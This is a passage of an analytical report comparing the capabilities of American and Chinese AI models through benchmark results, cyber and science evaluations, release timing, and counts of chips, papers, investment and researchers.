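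Raschka's estimate of 64 days is the shortest recent one and needs the most caution. It depends on one Moonshot model and one index. The index was a week old when Moonshot published the model's weights, and its scores depend heavily on the kind of task the model is good at.

### Developers choose their own tests

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro described the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show how honest testing could lead to both conclusions.

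| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | Yes | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | Yes | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | Yes | 79% | 74% |
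| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security puzzles | Yes | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No | 63% | 46% |

A developer who reported only the first five rows could fairly claim to have matched Opus 4.6. The last three rows suggest otherwise, and CAISI notes that none of those three tests appeared in DeepSeek's report. Over the whole suite, Opus 4.6 scored about 200 points higher, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high.

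DeepSeek's figures were accurate as far as CAISI could tell. The agency ran GPQA-Diamond itself and got the score DeepSeek had published. CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about which tests should be used to compare models.

Other Chinese developers left similar gaps in the benchmarks they published. Of the 35 that Moonshot published for K3, 24 tested agent tasks or image understanding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found none that tested very long documents, cyber skills, efficiency or serious mathematics. Its author still accepted that K3's coding was comparable to that of current American models, because the coding tests on Moonshot's list were demanding.

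Z.ai said GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and judged the Chinese model significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

Moonshot was more forthcoming about K3.1 Pro. Its comparison included Terminal-Bench Science, where the model scored 38% against 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Public questions and private ones

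Models can train on public questions, so a suite of public tests overstates the ability of models whose developers optimise for them most. Artificial Analysis changed its index in October 2026 partly for this reason. In the new version, v5, tests with private questions or hidden answers carry 60% of the weight. Within days, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed, because Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and K3.1 Pro fell nine points (see the table of standings).

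K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public at that point. The best score among models that anyone could download was 32, which was 26 points behind.

The nine points can't be read simply as the share of Kimi's score that came from leaked questions, because Artificial Analysis changed more than the secrecy of its tests. It also gave more weight to long practical tasks and added a new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks from open-source projects. A model's change to the code earns credit only if the project's maintainers would accept it, so code that runs but is badly written can score zero.

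Chinese models held up well on that test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and K3.1 Pro 25.5%, about the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro led every other model with 67%.

The big differences were in science and hard academic questions. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro fell from 52% on the older version to 37% on HLE-Diamond, the version used in the new index, while Opus 5.5 rose from 61% to 68%. This could have happened because questions from the older version leaked into K3.1 Pro's training data, or because the new version has more questions of a kind that K3.1 Pro does poorly on. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

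In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro did worst relative to Opus 4.6 on the two private tests, but its third-worst result was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Leaks and task difficulty probably each account for some of the disagreement between estimates.

Private tests also leave out some abilities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is mostly text and in English, so a Chinese company's work on Chinese-language ability doesn't raise its score.

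### Effort settings and test software

Most current models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and this setting can affect the score more than the choice of model. On v5 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost of an average task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would score about 35, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Depending on the setting, an analyst using the same test could put Anthropic's model 12 points ahead of Moonshot's or 11 points behind it.

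*On Kimi K3* points out that K3's benchmark scores all came from its maximum setting, while testers typically ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with far fewer tokens, so the published comparisons made the gap look smaller than it was. CAISI avoids this problem by running the models it compares at their highest settings, which shows what each can do at best. A business with a fixed budget would instead want to compare what models can do for the same money, and Chinese models often look better in that comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

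Scores also depend on the software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model its instructions and tools and limits how much it can write. CAISI warns that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffolding and token limits.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score by as much as the gap between a Chinese and an American model. When CAISI ran three mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, it used a template recommended by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without the template, the scores fell by 5% to 10%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are one to five points apart on the same tests.

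Franzen gives the example of K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis measured at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the best result of any model. Moonshot's own table lists it at 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That table combines Moonshot's tests with scores published by others, who used different software. A difference of one or two points between scores measured with different software doesn't show which model is better.

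### The day of measurement

*On Kimi K3* points out that China seems to fall further behind every day until its next release, and then seems to catch up. Journalists write about Chinese models when they come out, so the lags reported in the news are close to the minimum.

CAISI and Raschka also measure from the release date. Epoch AI averages over every day, including those between releases, so its seven-month average should be longer than a typical release-day lag on the same scale. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days when its weights came out to 93 days on 3 December.

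Estimates also depend on the choice of release date. Developers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service from 23 October, 12 days before its weights were due to be released. Using the earlier date would reduce Raschka's figure to 52 days.

### Models that companies hold back

All these estimates compare released models. If American companies hold finished models longer before release than Chinese companies do, the measured lag is shorter than the real lag by the difference. For example, if an American company waits three months to release a finished model and a Chinese company waits one month, a public lag of five months corresponds to a real lag of seven.

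Tang Jie, the co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), warned at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that success with open models could mislead people, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said the gap with the United States "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many models that they had not released. Tang has no access to those models, but he had little to gain from talking down his own industry a few days after his company had sold shares to the public.

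*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* applied the same argument to Kimi K3. Its author suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the legal rules for releasing them were unclear, and that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had probably finished training. He also thought that American companies' longer safety testing could add a month to the real gap.

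Later releases partly supported his view. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 47 days after K3, and GPT-6 Astra was also available by the autumn. These dates don't prove that either model was finished by 16 July. The best-documented delay between internal and outside access is for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use six weeks before its partners could, about a third of a four-month lag.

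Chinese companies also have internal versions, and outsiders don't know how long they hold them before release. *On Kimi K3* describes DeepSeek as having shipped R1 as soon as it could, with flaws it fixed in a later version. If that is typical, Chinese companies release their models quickly, and correcting for release delays makes the estimated American lead longer.

The correction would grow if American companies began testing models for several more months before release, because the public lag would shrink even if nothing changed inside the laboratories. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the true American lead, and perhaps widen it, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from.

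### Can CAISI judge Chinese models fairly?

CAISI's figures get a lot of attention because they come from a government, but some readers may distrust them for the same reason. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which writes the rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. A finding that Chinese models are far behind can serve as evidence that those rules work.

Outsiders also can't fully check CAISI's methods. PortBench, one of the three tests that account for most of V4 Pro's deficit, is CAISI's own benchmark, and its tasks are private. In May 2026, CAISI said it would publish a detailed description later, but the July assessment gave only a short one. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, another of the three, CAISI ran only some of the tasks for V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score.

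CAISI's main defence is that it committed to the set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. To test the Chinese models fairly, it ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and used Z.ai's prompt for mathematics even though this raised GLM-5.2's scores. It checked its setup by reproducing the developers' published results on GPQA-Diamond for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and on a 2026 mathematics contest for GLM-5.2.

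This is a good answer to the charge that CAISI cherry-picked results or ran the models badly, but a weaker one to the charge that it cherry-picked the subjects to test. CAISI decided in advance to give cyber skills a fifth of the weight and to leave out areas such as web design, where Chinese models have beaten American ones. In July it also tested the American models with some safety filters turned off to measure their full ability, though most customers can't use those versions.

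PortBench's secrecy is hard to avoid, since developers could train on the tasks if they were published. Outsiders can still compare CAISI's results with those of testers who have no stake in American trade policy. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles written by the independent ARC Prize Foundation, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag is close to CAISI's, and Artificial Analysis also found a wider gap when it moved to private tests. CAISI could still be off by a month or two in either direction, but if its results were heavily biased, the others would have to share that bias by coincidence.

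### Forecasts of catching up

Anthropic's Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and was widely regarded as the best model in the world. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes it as probably a smaller model distilled from the more powerful Mythos Preview. The two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, at 160 and an estimated 161. People soon began guessing when China would have a model as good.

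Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, reported an exchange on X. Elon Musk, who runs the American AI company xAI, wrote that a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would "probably" arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", which the newspaper took to mean before the end of 2026. GLM-5.2 had just come second to Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding ranking.

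That ranking was weak evidence for the forecast. A few weeks later, CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview.

Tang turned out to be right on one index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Fable 5.1 seems to have been the first closed model to reach that score, so its predecessor, Fable 5, must have scored lower. Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November, just under five months after Fable 5 came out. Moonshot is Tang's competitor, but he had been talking about China. Musk's guess was at least two months too late.

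The result is less certain on Epoch AI's index. K3 scored 157.3 in the September data, less than three points below Fable 5. At its recent pace, Moonshot would close that gap in about two and a half months, and K3.1 Pro came three months after K3. K3.1 Pro could therefore plausibly match Fable 5 on this index too, although the scores for K3 and Fable 5 come from different editions. K3.1 Pro's gains were also concentrated in agent tasks, so it could fall short on an index that includes a lot of mathematics.

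The newsletter's own forecast was more cautious, with Moonshot reaching Mythos Preview's level in late December 2026 and 7 November as the early end of the range. If K3.1 Pro is really as strong as Fable 5.1, Moonshot beat even the early date.

China was still behind the United States after matching Fable 5, because Anthropic had released two newer versions by the end of November. The newsletter's author also extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, which showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models passing American ones late that year. The February date looks very unlikely, since Fable 5.2 is 18 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. On Epoch AI's index, his trend lines never crossed.

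Chinese researchers have mostly been cautious about their chances of overtaking American labs. At the January conference in Beijing, speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years (2029 to 2031) at under 20%, and one called even that highly optimistic. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could well be Chinese by then, as had happened with electric cars.

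## Does the gap depend on the task?

In July 2026, people voting on Arena preferred the web pages that Moonshot's Kimi K3 built to those of any American model. Later that month, British and American government testers found that K3 completed none of the tasks at the hardest level of a cyber test, while the leading American models completed about half. K3's lag of four to five months on Epoch AI's index therefore combines skills in which it was ahead with others in which it was much further behind.

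### Cyber skills

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after its release. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network on which a model must complete a chain of 32 steps, which the testers think would take a human expert about 20 hours.

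| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed at the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six and seven. The gap with slightly older American models is less clear. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts when UK AISI tested it in the spring, and its lead over K3 could easily be chance.

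UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, they turned off some of the American models' safety filters. The simulated network had no defenders, so the scores don't show how any of these models would do against a well-run company.

The size of the gap also depends on which American models the testers include. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured ExploitBench scores of 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. All three were well below the 76% average in the joint assessment, perhaps because that average includes newer models or because the test conditions differed. K3's 32% was not far below the score of Opus 4.8, which had come out seven weeks before K3. This comparison is rough, since the two assessments' scores for GLM-5.2 differed by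 three points.

The cyber gap looks more moderate when measured in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience, and on a smaller number of simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

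DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. It was five months behind on the short tasks, and on The Last Ones it scored below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. The headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates V4 Pro's gap. However, the institute thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

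Epoch AI's separate cyber index, which combines about 15 benchmarks, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best American models, as Barry reported. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so its cyber skills were roughly at the level those models had reached in January or February. That is a larger gap than the headline of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) suggests. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and a model at the February level would have missed both. UK AISI warned that its own estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

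These lags are for open-weight models. Both models in UK AISI's published comparison are Chinese, so its figures are a fair guide to the lag of China's open models, but not of closed ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max.

It is unclear why K3 was so much weaker at cyber tasks than at coding. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained this way would learn a lot about programming and little about exploiting flaws. That fits K3's scores, but Moonshot may instead have had little interest in cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 became much better at finding security flaws after Z.ai deliberately added training data and practice environments, so a weak score can reflect a company's priorities as well as its limits.

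### Mathematics and science

American and Chinese models score about the same on school-level contest mathematics. CAISI's three sets of contest problems total only 143 problems. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on each set, while GPT-5.5 scored in the same range on two sets and 100% on the third. On the 30-problem set, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference of one problem.

The gap was much wider on FrontierMath. K3 scored 39% on the hardest tier, about fifty points below the best American scores. It also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so it lagged by more than seven months on this benchmark, compared with about five on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

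In science too, Chinese models did well on exam questions and much worse on tasks closer to research. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. But on Terminal-Bench Science, where a model has to carry out the work on a computer, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, a later model, was 25 points behind Opus 5.5.

One explanation, from *On Kimi K3*, is that Moonshot was closer to the American companies in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, than in pre-training. This would also fit R1, which matched o1 on contest mathematics but trailed it badly on recall of facts. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it directly because the American companies don't publish their base models.

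### Coding

Chinese models have come closest to American ones in coding. On Arena's ranking of web pages, K3 was rated 1,678 and Anthropic's Fable 5 was rated 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. That lead means people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 56% of the time. K3 came first in six of the seven page categories and second in games.

K3 also did well on larger programming jobs in Moonshot's own comparison, summarised in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. It came first on ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, second on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and third on Frontier SWE. It was about level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

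Moonshot AI acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that its model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

CAISI's software tests were less favourable to other Chinese models. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On the private PortBench, they scored 42% and 78%. Both benchmarks test software skill, but the gap was six points on the first and 36 on the second.

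K3's results suggest that the secrecy of PortBench's tasks isn't the full explanation. The Decoder reported that only Fable 5 did better than K3 on AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis test of long office projects that also has private tasks. But K3 and GLM-5.2 come from different companies, so one company's success on a private test doesn't rule out that the other trained on public ones.

### Long tasks

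The time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete half the time, would be a natural way to compare countries, but METR has tested few Chinese models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists when it added each one:

| Date added | Chinese models |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 27 June 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models |
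| 19 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking |

METR concluded from the June tests that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work on their own about as well as the frontier models of late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year or slightly more. Every model METR added to its list between December 2025 and May 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The list isn't a complete record of the strongest models, METR warns, because METR has limited capacity and prioritizes tests that help assess risks. Open-weight models also take extra work to test, because METR has to find a company that can run them reliably without keeping data from the private tasks.

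METR also moved to a larger set of tasks in 2026, and a forum user, louismegatron, found no results for Chinese models on it. So METR's measurements can't show how Chinese and American models compared during 2026, when both improved quickly.

louismegatron used the older data to argue that a Chinese model can match the leading Western ones of its time by trying each task twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

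1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A second attempt would raise a model's success rate from 50% to 75% only if the model had an even chance on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, a second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. The user would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

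Repeated attempts help more when a model fails because it is unreliable. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If that were its true success rate, it would need about 12 attempts to match the strongest American model's 70% chance of success in one attempt. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the number needed could be much lower or higher.

Other measures of long tasks give mixed results. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5 on cyber tasks, which is also its figure for how long the horizon of recent models takes to double. GLM-5 could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. UK AISI found longer lags on its simulated networks than on its short tasks, but it considers the networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled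 because it lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. K3's second place on AA-Briefcase shows that long tasks aren't always a weakness for Chinese models.

### What an average hides

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains and estimated an overall lag of eight months. The table gives the average accuracy of V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in each domain, with benchmarks weighted equally.

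| Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 71.0% | 32.0% | 39.0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 79.0% | 46.0% | 33.0 |
| Software engineering | 79.5% | 59.0% | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 87.5% | 82.0% | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 98.3% | 96.3% | 2.0 |
| Average of the five | 83.1% | 63.1% | 20.0 |

The average gap is 20 points, but only software engineering has a gap close to that. Even there the average is misleading, because V4 Pro was seven points behind on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench. Counting only mathematics and science gives a gap of about four points, while counting only cyber and abstract reasoning gives 36.

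CAISI's single rating for each model can mislead in the same way. CAISI rated V4 Pro slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, at 800 against 749. The two scored within three points on every cyber, software and science test. V4 Pro was most clearly ahead in contest mathematics, by three to seven points. Much of its higher rating therefore seems to come from the domain where the leading models are hardest to tell apart.

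A national average also hides differences between companies. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on CAISI's security puzzles and V4 Pro about 32%, but V4 Pro scored slightly higher on PortBench. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind overall. Someone who can choose a different Chinese model for each task will face a slightly smaller gap than any one model's scores suggest.

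### Which skills matter most

How much a gap in one skill matters depends on why someone is measuring it. UK AISI measures the cyber lag because it shows roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's frontier cyber abilities. If the lag is four months, defenders have about four months to repair their systems, even if China is strong in web design.

A gap in coding matters more to a business than a gap in mathematics. Contest mathematics deserves very little weight for any purpose, because the tests no longer separate the leading models. Front-end design deserves some weight in commercial comparisons but little in judgements about research, because voters partly reward attractive pages.

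Skills that speed up AI research deserve the most weight in a forecast, because they affect how fast each country will improve. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives the example of efficient chip code, which lets researchers test new ideas by running more small experiments on the same chips. K3's strength on KernelBench therefore matters more than its lead in web pages. But research also involves unfamiliar problems and long projects with no answer to copy. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench Science probably test the ability to handle these better than coding benchmarks do, and Chinese models were far behind on all three.

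The gaps can also change within months. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July, and Franzen wrote in October that K3.1 Pro was good at software-security work. If Moonshot chose to train for cyber skills as Z.ai did, K3's July scores could soon understate what Chinese models can do.

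## What do counts of chips, researchers and papers show about each country?

Governments and think tanks often judge a country's strength in AI by counting research inputs, such as money, chips and people, or outputs other than models, such as papers and patents. These counts cover dozens of countries, while most benchmark comparisons of models cover two. However, different counts put different countries ahead, and several are poor guides to who builds the best models.

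The table gives the latest American and Chinese figures from the *AI Index Report 2026* by Stanford HAI.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% of the world total | 17.8% |
| Citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| The year's 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
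| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 |

### Papers and patents

The publication count covers English-language papers in computer science. Each paper counts once for every country where one of its authors works. For 39% of the papers, the country is unknown. Without those papers in the total, China's share would be about 29% and the US share about 12%.

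Europe and India also published more AI papers than the United States in 2024, with 11.1% and 7.6% of the total. Yet Europe produced only two notable models in 2025, and India isn't among the countries listed. Universities wrote about two-thirds of the papers, while companies built more than 90% of the notable models. The companies' best work has also become less visible in journals, as they contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024.

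Counting only the most-cited papers gives a more plausible ranking, with the United States just ahead of China. The American total fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Epoch AI's measured lag did not narrow steadily like this. It ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025 and was about eight months at the end.

Papers may still be an early sign of strength, because the people who write them can go on to build models. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American intelligence company Recorded Future, counted papers accepted from 2021 to 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Tsinghua University in Beijing came first with 643. Its staff and graduates founded Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which later built some of the strongest Chinese models.

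Patents have been a worse guide to capability. The American share of AI patents fell from 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024, yet every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. Inventors cite American patents more often, and Stanford HAI estimates that 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations fit the model rankings better, but inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and researchers dispute how well citations measure a patent's importance. Patents are probably a better sign of how widely a country's industries apply AI, which is how Recorded Future uses them.

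### Notable models

The count of notable models comes from Epoch AI, whose staff pick models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. The United States had the most, followed by China, then South Korea with five. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each.

This order is closer to the benchmark results than the order by papers or patents, as expected, since high capability is one of the reasons for including a model. The count is still a poor measure of the size of a gap. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Moonshot had three, but a company that releases many versions of a model isn't necessarily further ahead. LG's research arm built four models on the list, which probably make up most of South Korea's five. When Artificial Analysis tested Korean models the following summer, it singled out two other companies.

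### Money and chips

American companies received 23 times as much private AI investment as Chinese ones in 2025. That comparison leaves out some of the money that reaches Chinese companies through guidance funds, which governments set up to invest public and private money together. Recorded Future cites an American study that found these funds had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $16.7 billion a year from 2013. Adding that yearly amount to China's private total would reduce the ratio to about ten to one.

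The true figure probably lies between ten and 23, because the study defined AI companies very broadly and the private total already includes some guidance-fund money. Investment data rank the two countries correctly, but even at the lower figure, an analyst with only those data would have expected China to lag by much more than six to eight months.

The number of data centres is a poor measure of compute because a small building counts the same as a huge one. By this measure China ranks fourth, behind Germany and Britain. Ranking countries by the electricity their data centres use puts the United States first and China second, which is more believable.

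The number of AI chips in each country is harder to find. Stanford HAI reports that the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, but it groups them by the company that designed them, not by the country that uses them. Nvidia designed over 60%, and Huawei a small but growing share.

*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an Epoch AI article, collects estimates of China's supply of AI chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Each runs at about 38% of an H100's speed, so together they equalled about 76,000 H100s, or about 1.4% of the roughly 5.3 million H100 equivalents added worldwide that year. China also legally received about a million Nvidia chips, mostly models with performance reduced to comply with American export rules, and smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands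 of better ones.

Chinese chips have improved quickly. The leading Western chip was about ten times as fast as the leading Chinese one in 2018 and three times as fast in mid-2025. But fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, reportedly worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Developers also complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

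A national total also does not show how the chips are divided among developers. Dozens of Chinese developers share the supply, and each can train only on the chips it has. A country with fewer chips could train a larger model if one company had most of them.

Compute has tracked capability better than papers or patents, since American models have generally used more of it than Chinese ones. The comparison is now less certain because American companies no longer publish their training compute. Compute figures also help show whether China has the means to be a peer. Over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips, so even a Chinese model that matched an American one usually depended on American chip designs.

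### Do talent, electricity and data predict progress?

In December 2026, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, wrote that Americans put too much weight on China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data. Her subject was "pacing", the proposal that American companies slow down their most advanced work. Opponents say China would use the time to overtake, but Qian argued that these three resources would do little to help it catch up.

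She argues that a few famous returns to China, such as that of Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin, don't amount to a general movement. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as the leading American ones and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

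The 87 researchers are good evidence that few people who had settled in the United States went home. They are little evidence about people who trained in China and never left, a group that includes many of DeepSeek's staff. Stanford HAI also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. More still arrived than left, but a study of people who emigrated before 2019 can't show whether Chinese graduates are increasingly staying at home.

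DeepSeek's size could also suggest that a large workforce doesn't matter much, since the company built a model about eight months behind the frontier with a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 similarly found that a small, experienced team could achieve a lot if it had enough money for compute.

Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. She objects that China has less electricity per person, that its industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply, and that power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks.

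Her point about chips is much stronger than the other two. Data centres need spare generating capacity rather than a high supply per person, and China has plenty of spare capacity. David Fishman, a specialist in China's power sector, told Fortune (2025) that China has always kept at least twice the generating capacity it needs. He thought the United States couldn't compete effectively on energy infrastructure.

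Cheap power can also partly make up for weaker chips. Blablová and Rahman's figures imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about twice as much electricity as Nvidia's B200 for the same amount of computing. A country with a large electricity surplus could supply the extra power. China would still need to make far more chips, so its electricity could become a real advantage if Huawei and SMIC solve their manufacturing problems, but it is much less useful until then.

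Qian points out that American and Chinese companies pre-train on largely the same web pages, only about 1.1% of which are in Chinese. Big Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Pre-training also uses a shrinking share of compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that pre-training would fall from 67% of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training would rise from 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised tasks and expert answers, which China's data industry is less able to supply.

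Recorded Future thought the United States probably had the advantage in high-quality training data. Chinese developers can get some specialised data by distilling American models, but that depends on those models existing.

The main limit of Qian's argument is its time span. She asks whether these resources would change the frontier during a possible slowdown. They could matter more over ten years, which is long enough for a country to build chip factories and train a generation of researchers. Her figures therefore give good reason not to expect China to overtake soon, but weaker reason to expect the gap to last.

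### Adding the counts together

Some analysts combine many measures to compare countries overall. In May 2025, Recorded Future compared the United States and China on funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI through the economy, model performance and compute. It concluded that China either trailed or had no clear lead in each area. It expected China to remain a close second and thought a lasting Chinese lead was unlikely by 2030, the target date in the Chinese government's plan.

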